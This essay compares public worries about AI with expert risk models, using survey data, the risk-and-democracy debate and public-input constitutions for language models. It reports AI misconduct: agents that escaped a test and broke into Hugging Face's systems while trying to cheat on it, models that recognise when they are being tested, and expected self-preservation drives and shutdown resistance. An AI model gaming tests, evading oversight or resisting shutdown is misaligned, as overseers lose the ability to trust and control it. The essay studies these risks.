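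Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc, in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, think the difference arises because offshoring benefits an identifiable group of outsiders, while automation doesn't. That may have changed since Borwein and colleagues' paper came out in December 2024, as commentators like Krugman now say that people associate AI with a handful of very rich men. If Baccini and colleagues are right, a candidate who promised protection from AI today might do better.

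### The untested crossover

No published experiment appears to have increased the threat to people's jobs and then measured how much they worry about misuse or loss of control, so the central prediction of the job-insecurity theory is untested. Heinrich and Witko, in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gave people information about how technology will affect work to study their views on regulation. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a paper for a conference in April 2026, describes an experiment that corrects people's beliefs about the automation risk in their own job, but it measures economic anxiety and support for policies. Either experiment could have tested whether a threat to jobs increases worry about misuse by including one more question, for example about AI-designed weapons.

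Battiston and colleagues sorted participants' arguments about intervention into job losses, other objections to AI (such as security risks or harm to humanity) and arguments in favour of markets. This allows an approximate test of the crossover prediction, which implies that the pessimistic statement should have increased the other objections as well as mentions of job losses. There was no clear increase in the other objections. In the United States, mentions of job losses rose by 11.5 points, while other objections rose by 1.6 points, with an uncertainty range of about −2.5 to +5.7.

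Participants could give only two arguments, however, so a new one about jobs may have pushed out another. The Italian results fit this explanation, with mentions of job losses up by 17.3 points and other objections down by 5.2. In the United States, the optimistic statement lowered mentions of job losses by 3.3 points and raised other objections by 4.9. Praise for AI probably didn't make Americans more afraid of it, so the two-argument limit may explain that rise too. If a quarter of the people who newly mentioned jobs dropped another objection to make room, the results would not show a real crossover of 3 points.

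Haslberger and colleagues asked about AI's threat to humanity as well as to jobs. In July 2023, they had 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts do three office tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to, expecting the users to become more afraid for their jobs. The users' fear for their jobs did not change, but they were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it.

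The threat to jobs didn't change, so this isn't a test of the crossover either. It does show that worry about humanity can fall while worry about one's job stays the same. But a chatbot's help with an email is very little evidence about whether a future system could threaten humanity, so worry seems to have fallen more because people formed a good impression of AI than because they learned something about that risk.

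Differences between men and women offer a weak test of whether fear for jobs drives fear for humanity. Using ChatGPT cut the share of women who feared losing their job to someone with better technology skills from 13% to 7%, while the share of men rose from 8% to 10%. If fear for jobs drives fear for humanity, women's fear for humanity should have fallen more than men's. Haslberger and colleagues found no significant difference, but with a sample of this size they could easily have missed a difference half as large as the 8-point gap between the changes in job fears.

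Messages about jobs can affect attitudes to other things, including democracy. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026), by Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, reports preregistered experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Those who read that AI would replace human labour trusted democracy less than those who read that it would create work. Such messages could plausibly affect attitudes to other AI risks too, and some of the distrust found among people who worry about AI may come from worry about jobs. The researchers did not test why this happens, and the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes only the two opposing scenarios, so the promise of new jobs may have raised trust instead of the threat lowering it.

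People who read the text about AI replacing jobs were also less willing to get involved in the politics of AI. Battiston and colleagues found roughly the reverse. Their pessimistic statement made people more willing to sign a petition than their optimistic one did. A bleak forecast may discourage people unless they are given something specific to do.

Evidence is a little better on the reverse effect, whether reading about catastrophe changes worry about jobs. The articles about catastrophe that Hou and colleagues used in early 2026 did not change beliefs about AI replacing workers. But their questions were mostly about whether AI would match doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years, and whether people would prefer AI to human doctors and teachers. Someone could become much more afraid of unemployment without changing any of those answers.

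Most of the experiments on job threats took place between July 2023 and November 2024, when fewer people had used AI at work. Hartley and colleagues estimated that the percentage of American workers who used it was in the mid-to-high 30s at the end of 2025. By March 2026, more employed Americans feared for their own jobs than a year earlier. A worker who reads today that AI could take their job has more experience to check the claim against, so they might learn less from the same message but find it easier to believe.

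## How public worries compare with expert models of AI risk

A person's worry can be about AI and respond to evidence but still be mistaken. They may fear a harm that AI is unlikely to cause, misunderstand how the harm would come about, or badly misjudge how likely it is. People who ask whether the public's worries "track" those of experts often don't separate these three issues, although the public can agree with experts on one and disagree on another.

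A member of the public and an expert agree on the harm if they name the same bad outcome. Someone who expects robots to hate us and wipe us out fears the same outcome as many safety researchers, but has different causal steps in mind. In Musk's example, a strawberry-picking AI ends civilization without hating anyone. Another person may describe the researchers' steps accurately but think the outcome is 90% likely, when the researchers say 5%. Someone else may say 5% because it sounds sensible, without knowing how the disaster would happen.

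These mistakes have different consequences. A voter who gets the steps wrong may support a useless remedy, such as a ban on robots that look menacing, while one who gets only the probability wrong will support a sensible remedy but give it too much or too little priority. Pollsters mostly ask about harms, sometimes about probabilities and hardly ever about steps. The best evidence is therefore on whether the public and experts worry about the same harms, which is the weakest indicator of whether people understand the risk.

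### What experts say when asked the same questions

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions between August and October 2024. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered subjects from engineering to business and ethics. Nobody knows what a representative sample of AI experts would look like, so the expert results describe only those who replied.

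The table shows the percentage of each group who were extremely or very concerned about each of four harms, according to McClain, Kennedy and colleagues' *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025).

| Harm | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information | 66 | 70 |
| Less connection between people | 57 | 37 |
| Job loss | 56 | 25 |
| Biased decisions | 55 | 55 |

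The public and the experts differed slightly more in their overall feelings about AI than on any of these harms, with 51% of the public and 15% of the experts more concerned than excited. The experts were still just as worried as the public about bias and slightly more worried about inaccurate information. They were less likely to be more concerned than excited mainly because they expected much more good from AI.

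Experts and the public seem to disagree more about AI's benefits than about its harms. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares a survey of 4,260 AI researchers around the world with a 2023 survey of the UK public. The two groups had the same top three harms: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the public thought AI would have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers. The paper also cites a survey by Bao and colleagues in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. A question about whether people are more concerned or excited can't show whether the two groups disagree about harms or benefits.

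### What the 3% figure measures

O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, which *Nature* covered in April 2026, also produced the finding that only 3% of AI researchers prioritize existential risk. Researchers answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team read 3,718 answers, sorted them into about 50 categories and put 3.4% under existential risk. The most common categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

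The 3% figure is the share of researchers who named existential risk as their biggest worry. It doesn't measure how many think it likely or serious. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still write "misinformation", because misinformation is happening now. Voters do something similar when they call extinction likely but leave AI out of their top two issues. The 3% figure is therefore compatible with an earlier survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% of researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

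The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Alignment and control (4.0% of answers) and human disempowerment (1.0%) were separate categories. Merging them with existential risk would give up to 8.4%, more than jobs and almost as much as misinformation. The total could be slightly lower because one answer could go into as many as three categories. Merging the misuse categories would give an even larger total, since nearly a quarter of researchers mentioned misuse, malicious use, overuse or uncritical use. A fair summary is that researchers worried much more about what people will do with AI than about AI acting on its own, but that worry about control was well above 3%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, also writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story".

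Fewer than one in ten of the invited researchers took part. They responded in June and July 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer (Tech Brew, 2025). Among researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk, compared with 1% of those who did not. If progress since then has convinced more researchers that human-level AI is inevitable, the overall figure of 3% would probably be higher today.

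### Experts who disagree with each other

Public worries are hard to compare with expert opinion because experts disagree. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These views are compatible, and at least 20% of respondents must have held both. Respondents split more sharply on the steps in the argument for catastrophic risk. About half expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and 35% thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly.

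Field describes two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. People in the first camp knew less about ideas from safety research such as instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek certain things, including their own survival. Field concludes that explaining such ideas better would help. That may be right, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety, so their concern could have led to their knowledge.

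The survey is too small to settle the matter. All nine averages Field reports for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, so the survey probably included only seven such researchers. The paper is also inconsistent about how many participants had heard of instrumental convergence. The abstract gives 21%, but the results imply that at least 37% knew a little about it.

Individual experts are even further apart on the overall probability, which many of them call p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of 0% from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and almost 100% from Yudkowsky. Anthropic's Dario Amodei puts the chance that things go "really really badly" at 25%, according to Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains, experts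 have no standard way to calculate p(doom) and don't all mean the same thing by doom.

Reasonable people can reach estimates this far apart because moderate disagreements about each step multiply. If a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong in turn, someone who gives each a 90% chance will put the total at about 66%, while someone who gives each a 50% chance will put it at about 6%.

In Rethink Priorities' poll, Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction was about 15%, which falls within the range of expert estimates. LeCun would consider that far too high and Yudkowsky far too low, so we can conclude only that the public's estimate is not absurd.

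An estimate of extinction risk from AI may not mean much without an account of how the extinction would happen. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the AI Impacts survey, later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace, who leads that research, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Grace is right that this is worth knowing, but van Erven's complaint is also fair, and it applies equally to polls of the public.

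A bigger problem is that the surveys are old for such a fast-moving field. O'Donovan and colleagues and Pew surveyed experts in 2024, and AI Impacts did so in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said in February 2026 that several concerns, including deception and models' awareness that they are being tested, "were only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. Experts who dismissed these concerns in 2024 may have changed their minds since, and members of the public who already had them may have been ahead of the experts.

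### Six worries and the steps behind them

The table gives a simple risk model for six common worries. The ranks are among the 16 concerns in Travis M.'s survey for Clearer Thinking, except for misuse, where the comparison comes from Quinnipiac's poll.

| Worry | What has to happen | How Americans ranked it |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | AI can do the work; employers replace people with it; too few new jobs appear | 4th |
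| Misinformation and scams | AI makes convincing fakes cheaply; someone spreads them; people believe them and act on them | 1st and 2nd |
| Companion chatbots and loneliness | People turn to chatbots for company; chatbots displace friends or encourage harmful ideas; users end up isolated or hurt | 14th or 15th |
| Concentration of power | Only a few can afford the best AI; they come to need other people less; elections, courts and strikes stop restraining them | 5th |
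| Misuse for attack | AI supplies a skill attackers lack; they get past the safeguards; defences fail | Ahead of autonomous AI |
| Loss of control | An AI system pursues something its makers didn't intend; it gets around their limits; they can't stop it in time | 13th (superintelligence) |

**Job loss.** Employers are replacing some people with AI, but the numbers are still small. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month in an American workforce of roughly 160 million. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, to avoid admitting to poor sales. But the count leaves out people companies would have hired if not for AI.

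It is much less clear whether enough new jobs will appear. Goldman also estimates that data centers have added 319,000 construction jobs above the previous trend, more than the counted layoffs. But a laid-off graphic designer can't easily become an electrician. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, early evidence in the International AI Safety Report suggests that total employment may not fall, but that demand for entry-level workers in creative professions is already declining.

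The public and experts seem to disagree about whether losing particular jobs to AI will mean fewer jobs overall. In Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, 73% of both groups expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and about 60% of both expected fewer for journalists. But 64% of the public and only 39% of experts expected fewer jobs overall, so at least 34% of experts expected fewer cashier jobs but not fewer jobs overall. They may be right, but someone who builds language models knows much more about whether AI can do a job than about whether the economy will create another one, so the public's greater pessimism is not clearly a mistake.

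The public was less worried than experts about some jobs. Among the public, 33% expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62% of experts. The Minnesota trucker who pictured driverless trucks on the interstate was therefore closer to the experts than to most other Americans. For lawyers, 23% of the public expected job losses, compared with 38% of experts. If people were generally gloomy about AI and work, they should have been more pessimistic than experts about these jobs too.

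**Misinformation and scams.** Experts and the public agree most closely here. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but says there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is. It also reports that, in experiments, AI-written content can influence people as much as human-written content. People could already write propaganda by hand, so the danger is mostly that AI makes persuasive content easier to produce. Among Pew's experts, 61% expected AI to harm elections, compared with 50% of the public.

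The agreement may be slightly less impressive than it looks, because "inaccurate information" covers both mistakes and deliberate deception. A chatbot may give someone the wrong dose of a medicine, or a criminal may use AI to fake the voice of someone's daughter. Better models would reduce the mistakes but make the deception worse. O'Donovan and colleagues separated the two when they sorted researchers' answers, but the Pew question doesn't.

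**Companion chatbots and loneliness.** Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida did so in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. More than a dozen private suits also accuse the company of harm. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. So far, the suits' claims are allegations. Even if the courts accept all of them, they would show that chatbots can do serious harm, but not how often they do.

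Most adults told Pew they were highly concerned that AI will reduce connection between people, yet relationships with chatbots came near the bottom of Clearer Thinking's list. Perhaps people expect to lose human contact in other ways, such as when a machine replaces a receptionist or a colleague asks a chatbot instead of them. Or they may think that few people will befriend chatbots and that they won't be among them. Either way, they share the lawyers' and researchers' worry about losing human connection more than their explanation of how it happens.

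**Concentration of power.** The first step has largely happened. O'Donovan and colleagues note that the most advanced models are so large that they concentrate power in a few giant companies, and most of the researchers they surveyed thought the technology industry has too much influence over research priorities. The later steps are more speculative. A government that could replace its soldiers and tax collectors with AI would depend less on people's cooperation, but none has come close to doing so.

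Americans ranked the worry about concentration of power fifth, and the related worry about authoritarian control third. The official expert assessment, the International AI Safety Report, gives concentration of power much less space, and none of its eight sections on particular risks is about it. Bengio and colleagues deliberately limited the report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so the lack of a section is little evidence of how likely they think the risk is. But anyone who uses the report as the standard will wrongly conclude that the public is worried about something experts ignore.

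**Misuse for attack.** Bengio and colleagues, citing AI companies' own security analyses, report that criminals and groups with links to governments already use AI in cyberattacks. The evidence on biological weapons is about what models can do. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would give novices meaningful help. This doesn't show that the models would give such help, and a novice with good instructions would still need materials, equipment and luck.

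Both the public and experts see human users of AI as a more pressing danger than autonomous AI. In an Institute for Security and Technology survey on AI and American national security, conducted between April and July 2026, 72% of respondents put misuse by adversaries among the top three threats, more than chose any other threat. But Karanam found that few researchers who wrote "misuse" specified who would misuse what, so a member of the public who says only that bad people will get hold of AI has given about as detailed a risk model as many experts do.

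For humans to lose control of AI, it would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The Safety Report concluded in February that agents could not yet act alone for long enough for this to happen, but that this was changing rapidly, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*.

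That conclusion quickly became dated. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer half an hour. By the end of the year, the best agents could often do work that takes a skilled person a full day. By October 16, OpenAI had also published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). The models that escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face matched two items on Axios' list by getting around their limits and breaking into a real company's systems. But they were apparently trying to cheat on a test, which falls far short of a lasting plan to escape human control.

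The number 19 is hard to interpret, because OpenAI decides what to publish and a more secretive company would look safer. Tests can't fully make up for this. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell a test from real use, so developers may miss dangerous abilities before release.

Whether the public worries more than experts about loss of control depends on which question they are asked. In Pew's surveys, 35% of the public and 20% of experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans, while 18% of the public and 46% of experts thought it unlikely. But "major harm" could also mean a cyberattack or a plague. Superintelligence ranks near the bottom when people rate it alongside other dangers, and existential risk was not among the ten worries that researchers named most often.

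### How people's forecasts fit together

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) comes closer to testing whether people have a consistent picture. Between June and October 2024, the researchers asked 1,026 Swedes whether and when AI would bring about six developments. About 83% expected major medical breakthroughs, 41% a very large rise in unemployment, 39% a serious deterioration of democracy and 34% superintelligent machines beyond human control. Only 28% expected computers or robots that could do every type of job as well as humans.

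At least about 5% of the Swedes must have expected superintelligence without human-level AI, whereas most risk models assume that AI reaches human level first. These expectations can be coherent because the question about human-level AI was about all types of jobs. A person can believe that an AI will outwit every government but still be unable to do some manual jobs, such as plumbing. Experts' forecasts also depend on this wording. As Fors Connolly and colleagues point out, the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but didn't give the same chance to the automation of every occupation until 2116.

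People seem to connect robots doing every job with uncontrollable superintelligence. Among those who expected both, the expected dates correlated at 0.70, so those who expected one soon usually expected the other soon as well. Only about one Swede in ten expected uncontrollable superintelligence within ten years.

Fors Connolly and colleagues also used latent class analysis to sort people into optimists (47%), ambivalents (42%) and skeptics (11%). By my calculation from their figures, about four-fifths of those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence were ambivalents, most of whom also expected mass unemployment and damage to democracy. This could again reflect the general concern factor. But 81% of the ambivalents also expected medical breakthroughs, which we would not expect if they simply disliked AI. Like many experts, they seem to believe that AI will be very powerful, for good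 and ill.

These answers still aren't probabilities, because someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of uncontrollable superintelligence should answer that it will not happen. A strongly negative answer to a poll also doesn't show that people expect the outcome, since a plague would be terrible however unlikely it was. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), 1,100 Germans rated 71 statements about what AI might do in the next decade. Average ratings of risk and benefit together accounted for 96% of the differences in how positively people viewed the statements, and perceived likelihood made no significant difference.

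### Dividing money among several disasters

Even someone with the right probabilities could set the wrong priorities. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, had 2,072 Americans imagine running an organization with $100 million to spend on three unnamed disasters, any of which could end humanity. Participants learned the chance of each disaster and how much spending would reduce it. The aim was to maximize the chance of surviving all three, which is

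chance of surviving the first × chance of surviving the second × chance of surviving the third.

Because the chances of surviving each disaster multiply, it often makes sense to work on raising the lowest one. Elga and colleagues give an example in which humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one disaster and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 0.09 × 0.40 = 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% is a much larger increase, but it makes the chance of surviving both only 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%.

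Participants spread the money too evenly. They responded fairly well to how much good the money could do, but gave the chance of survival only about a quarter of the weight they should have. Describing the problem in terms of survival did not help, and neither did doing part of the arithmetic for them. Elga and colleagues suggest showing people complete spending plans, each with its effect on total risk, so people don't have to compare the disasters one at a time.

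The mistake matters much less at the probabilities most people have in mind than in the experiments, where the chance of survival could be as low as 1%. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving AI and a 99% chance of surviving an engineered plague. Cutting the risk from AI by one percentage point raises the total chance of survival by 0.99 points, and cutting the risk from the plague by one point raises it by 0.90 points. The first gain is only a tenth larger, so spending the money wherever it reduces risk most, as participants roughly tried to do, would be nearly right. Only someone with a p(doom) close to Yudkowsky's would lose much by following the participants' intuition.

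The experiments didn't name the disasters, so they can't show whether people give AI too much or too little weight compared with pandemics or nuclear war. But a list of worries may not accurately show people's priorities, since people who divide money too evenly among three disasters may also divide their concern too evenly among sixteen.

### Being right without being able to say why

Public worries about job loss, scams and the misuse of AI for attacks fit expert risk models well. People name harms that experts also name, the first steps toward those harms have already happened, and an ordinary person can usually describe those steps. Worry about loss of control fits in outline, but the probability is so disputed that nobody can say whether the public has it right. Worry about lost human connection fits less well, because it is unclear how people expect AI to cause that loss.

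People may sometimes be right for reasons they can't state. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, and few of them can have read that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, which is a good reason to doubt a company's assurance that its model passed the safety tests. Similarly, if Teslo is right that people reject a world without work because they sense they would lose leverage, they have grasped one step by which AI could concentrate power, though few would put it that way.

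The public may also know things that experts don't. The UK public ranked worse customer service fourth among harms, while the researchers ranked less social interaction fourth. Anyone who has spent half an hour trying to get past a chatbot to a person has better evidence about customer service than a researcher who has only read the accuracy figures.

It is easy to give public worries too much credit, because a writer can find a good argument for almost any worry after the fact. If someone would distrust AI companies just as much when the companies' tests were perfectly reliable, their distrust is right only by luck.

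Researchers could test whether people's worries match expert models through understanding or by luck. They could ask people to describe how a harm would happen before showing them any expert's account, and then change one step in the scenario. For example, they could tell a random half of participants that inspectors had tested a model in a way it could not detect. If those participants worried less than the others, the reliability of the tests was part of their reasoning, even if none had mentioned it.

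## What public attitudes can contribute to alignment priorities

A company that wants to make its AI systems safer has to decide which harms to work on first, what values the systems should follow, how much risk to accept and who should settle these questions. Public attitudes bear on all four decisions, but in different ways. Parts of each decision require knowing what causes what, while others require judging what matters more. Some parts also require consent, because taking a risk with AI could harm people other than those who chose to take it.

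| Decision | Causal knowledge | Value judgement | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms to work on first | How likely each harm is, and how much the work would reduce it | How bad each harm is compared with the others | Matters somewhat, since a neglected harm leaves someone exposed |
| What values AI should follow | Whether a written rule produces the intended behavior | Nearly everything else | Matters somewhat, since millions of people live with the same defaults |
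| How much risk to accept | How large the risk and the benefits are | How to weigh one against the other | Matters a great deal, since bystanders bear the risk too |
| Who decides | Which bodies are competent and can enforce their rules | What counts as a fair say | Matters a great deal |

Suppose a safety team has $10 million left. Its researchers estimate that the money could either prevent a tenth of one year's losses from AI scams or lower the chance of a loss-of-control disaster from 2.0% to 1.9%. The two options are equally good if

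0.1 × (badness of a year of scams) = 0.001 × (badness of the disaster),

which means that the disaster would have to be 100 times as bad as a year of scams. A person with no technical training can judge whether it would be worse than that, and a machine-learning researcher has no special authority on the question. But hardly anyone outside the field can tell whether the fall from 2.0% to 1.9% is realistic, and not many people inside it can either.

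In practice the division is less clear. People who deal with chatbots at work know things about them that researchers don't, and a researcher who has spent ten years on one risk may find it hard to accept that another is worse.

### The dispute over risk and democracy

Psychologists and lawyers argued about this long before AI, mostly over nuclear power and chemicals. In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed studies in which people rated dozens of hazards. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths per year. Lay people could also estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked, but their risk ratings also depended on factors such as how much they dreaded a hazard, whether people could control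 their exposure, and whether those who bore the risk also got the benefits. Slovic concluded that the lay idea of risk is richer than the expert one and includes legitimate concerns that expert assessments leave out.

If Slovic is right, some of what commentators call proxy worry is a judgement about the risk itself. Someone who says AI is dangerous because a few billionaires will profit while everyone else bears the risk is saying that the risk is unfairly distributed, which an expert who counts only expected deaths would leave out.

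The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has much less confidence in public fear. *Misfearing* (Sunstein, 2006) argues that people sometimes fear things that pose no significant danger and sometimes neglect serious risks. He attributes this to bounded rationality, meaning that people have limited time and attention and so rely on mental shortcuts. They judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, or react to how awful an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is. A government that follows such fears will spend heavily on small dangers and neglect large ones. As a remedy, *Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2005) proposes that experts compare costs and benefits, so that the law responds to the public's values but not to its blunders.

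A follower of Sunstein might use this argument to conclude that the public worries too little about AI catastrophe, rather than too much. Americans in the Clearer Thinking survey ranked scams far above superintelligence. Mental shortcuts could easily lead people to neglect superintelligence because nobody has encountered one, while many people know someone who has had a fraudulent phone call.

*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006) answered Sunstein's book with a different theory, cultural cognition, which holds that people tend to accept factual claims about danger that fit their picture of a good society. An egalitarian who distrusts big business will more readily believe that a factory is poisoning the river than an individualist who values free markets will. On this theory, people's fears express what kind of society they want, and cost-benefit analysis by experts "systematically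 detaches law from popular understandings of the ideal society". Kahan and colleagues admit that this detachment may also be the best argument for such analysis, since it keeps the law out of a divisive fight over whose worldview should win.

Sunstein replied that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality, not an alternative to it. In their rejoinder, *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) argued that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing popular perceptions of risk in this way.

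Both theories are useful for thinking about AI, but both have limits. The growing gap between American liberals and conservatives in their fear of extinction looks like cultural cognition. But whether an AI system will resist shutdown doesn't depend on anyone's politics, so estimates of that probability shouldn't be adjusted to suit people's worldviews. Respecting those worldviews can mean choosing, among remedies that work about equally well, one that doesn't require many Americans to admit they were wrong about capitalism.

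Sunstein's remedy, cost-benefit analysis, requires that experts roughly agree and that the public has reason to trust them. Experts disagree enormously about p(doom), and many of those who best understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that sell them. Cost-benefit analysis might work well for AI scams, where victims can report what they lost, but for loss of control the result would depend mostly on which expert supplied the probability.

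### When to discount a proxy worry

The political philosopher Robert Goodin gave a more general defense of filtering in the 1986 essay "Laundering Preferences". Goodin argued that a society may filter people's preferences before adding them together, for example by leaving out those that rest on a false belief. This need not be disrespectful, because people also have preferences about their preferences. A smoker who is trying to quit wouldn't want anyone to count the craving as a vote for cigarettes. Goodin also thought that people filter some of their own preferences when they have to defend a choice in public.

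Worries about AI that stand in for other worries seem easy to misrepresent as support for alignment research. Suppose 100 people tell a pollster that they are very worried about losing control of AI, but 60 of them are really thinking of a manager who sets their shifts without asking. Counting all 100 as support for research on how to shut down AI systems would overstate that support. Discarding the 60 would correct the figure but ignore a real grievance that they described imprecisely. It would be better to record their answers separately, so that the complaint reaches someone who regulates working hours.

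Someone still has to decide which people are worried about AI risk and which are worried about something else. Chiang did this on a podcast without asking the people he was describing. Interviewers could instead ask people whether they would still worry about losing control of AI if their manager treated them well. Those who answer no have presented a complaint about how they are treated at work as a worry about AI. If people answer yes, an analyst who still thinks they are talking about their manager needs better evidence than a resemblance between the two complaints.

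An analyst who counts a proxy worry as substantive may waste some research money, but one who dismisses a substantive worry ignores a warning. The warnings that are easiest to dismiss come from people with the least practice at explaining themselves. AI companies have an interest in dismissing substantive worries, because believing that the public is really upset about capitalism gives them a convenient reason not to change their models.

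### A constitution written by the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried to put the public's values into a language model directly. They used Constitutional AI, a training method based on a written list of principles called a constitution. A model compares possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the final model learns from these choices. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can read and debate such a list much more easily than thousands of separate choices by paid raters.

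*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,002 Americans who matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers left out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it, because earlier trials without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, since people in trials without examples had often been confused about what to propose. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or all of them if there were fewer, before adding one.

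Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per participant. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They removed a statement that AI should report illegal activity because the model had no way to report anything. That was a technical judgement at the time, but whether an agent that can send email should report illegal activity is a question of values, and a new exercise ought to put it to a vote.

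Next came the choice of winners. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, with roughly two-thirds in one and one-third in the other. The score of each statement was

share of the first group who agree × share of the second group who agree,

and a statement needed about 0.723 to get into the constitution. If 98% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller group agreed, the score would be 0.59 and the statement would fail, even though about 85% of all participants supported it. If 86% of each group agreed, it would pass with 0.74. No statement could pass without the agreement of at least 72% of both groups.

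*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That description is only partly accurate, because the smaller of the two groups had something close to a veto. But a minority that the software didn't recognize as a group had no such protection. If 5% of participants strongly objected to a principle and were spread evenly across the two groups, their objection hardly affected its score.

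About half the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Over half of its principles encouraged good behavior, while Anthropic's focused more on preventing bad behavior. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Human raters judging harmlessness slightly favored the model with Anthropic's constitution. Its 22-point lead on a chess-style rating scale means it would win about 53% of comparisons.

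Oddly, the model with the public's constitution gave answers to opinion-poll questions that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. Americans apparently wanted a chatbot more neutral than they are, and a developer who trained a model to imitate the public's opinions would have missed that.

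According to its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic added a principle from the exercise, on understanding and accessibility for people with disabilities, to Claude's constitution. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that no one had yet investigated how far such a model follows any specific principle. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, although people's values differ most in such conflicts. They asked people how a chatbot should behave and did not ask which dangers Anthropic should study first.

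### What OpenAI did with public input

OpenAI began by giving ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try out democratic ways of deciding what rules AI should follow. That June, it also took part in an assembly where 1,000 American survey participants helped set the agenda for an online discussion. According to a speech transcript from PDIS, a digital innovation office in Taiwan's government, the assembly used a tool for ranking competing values such as honesty and harmlessness. The 2024 paper *Chain of Alignment* describes a later method of the same name, which divides the work much as the table at the start of this section does. Members of the public state the objectives, and experts work out which rules would achieve them.

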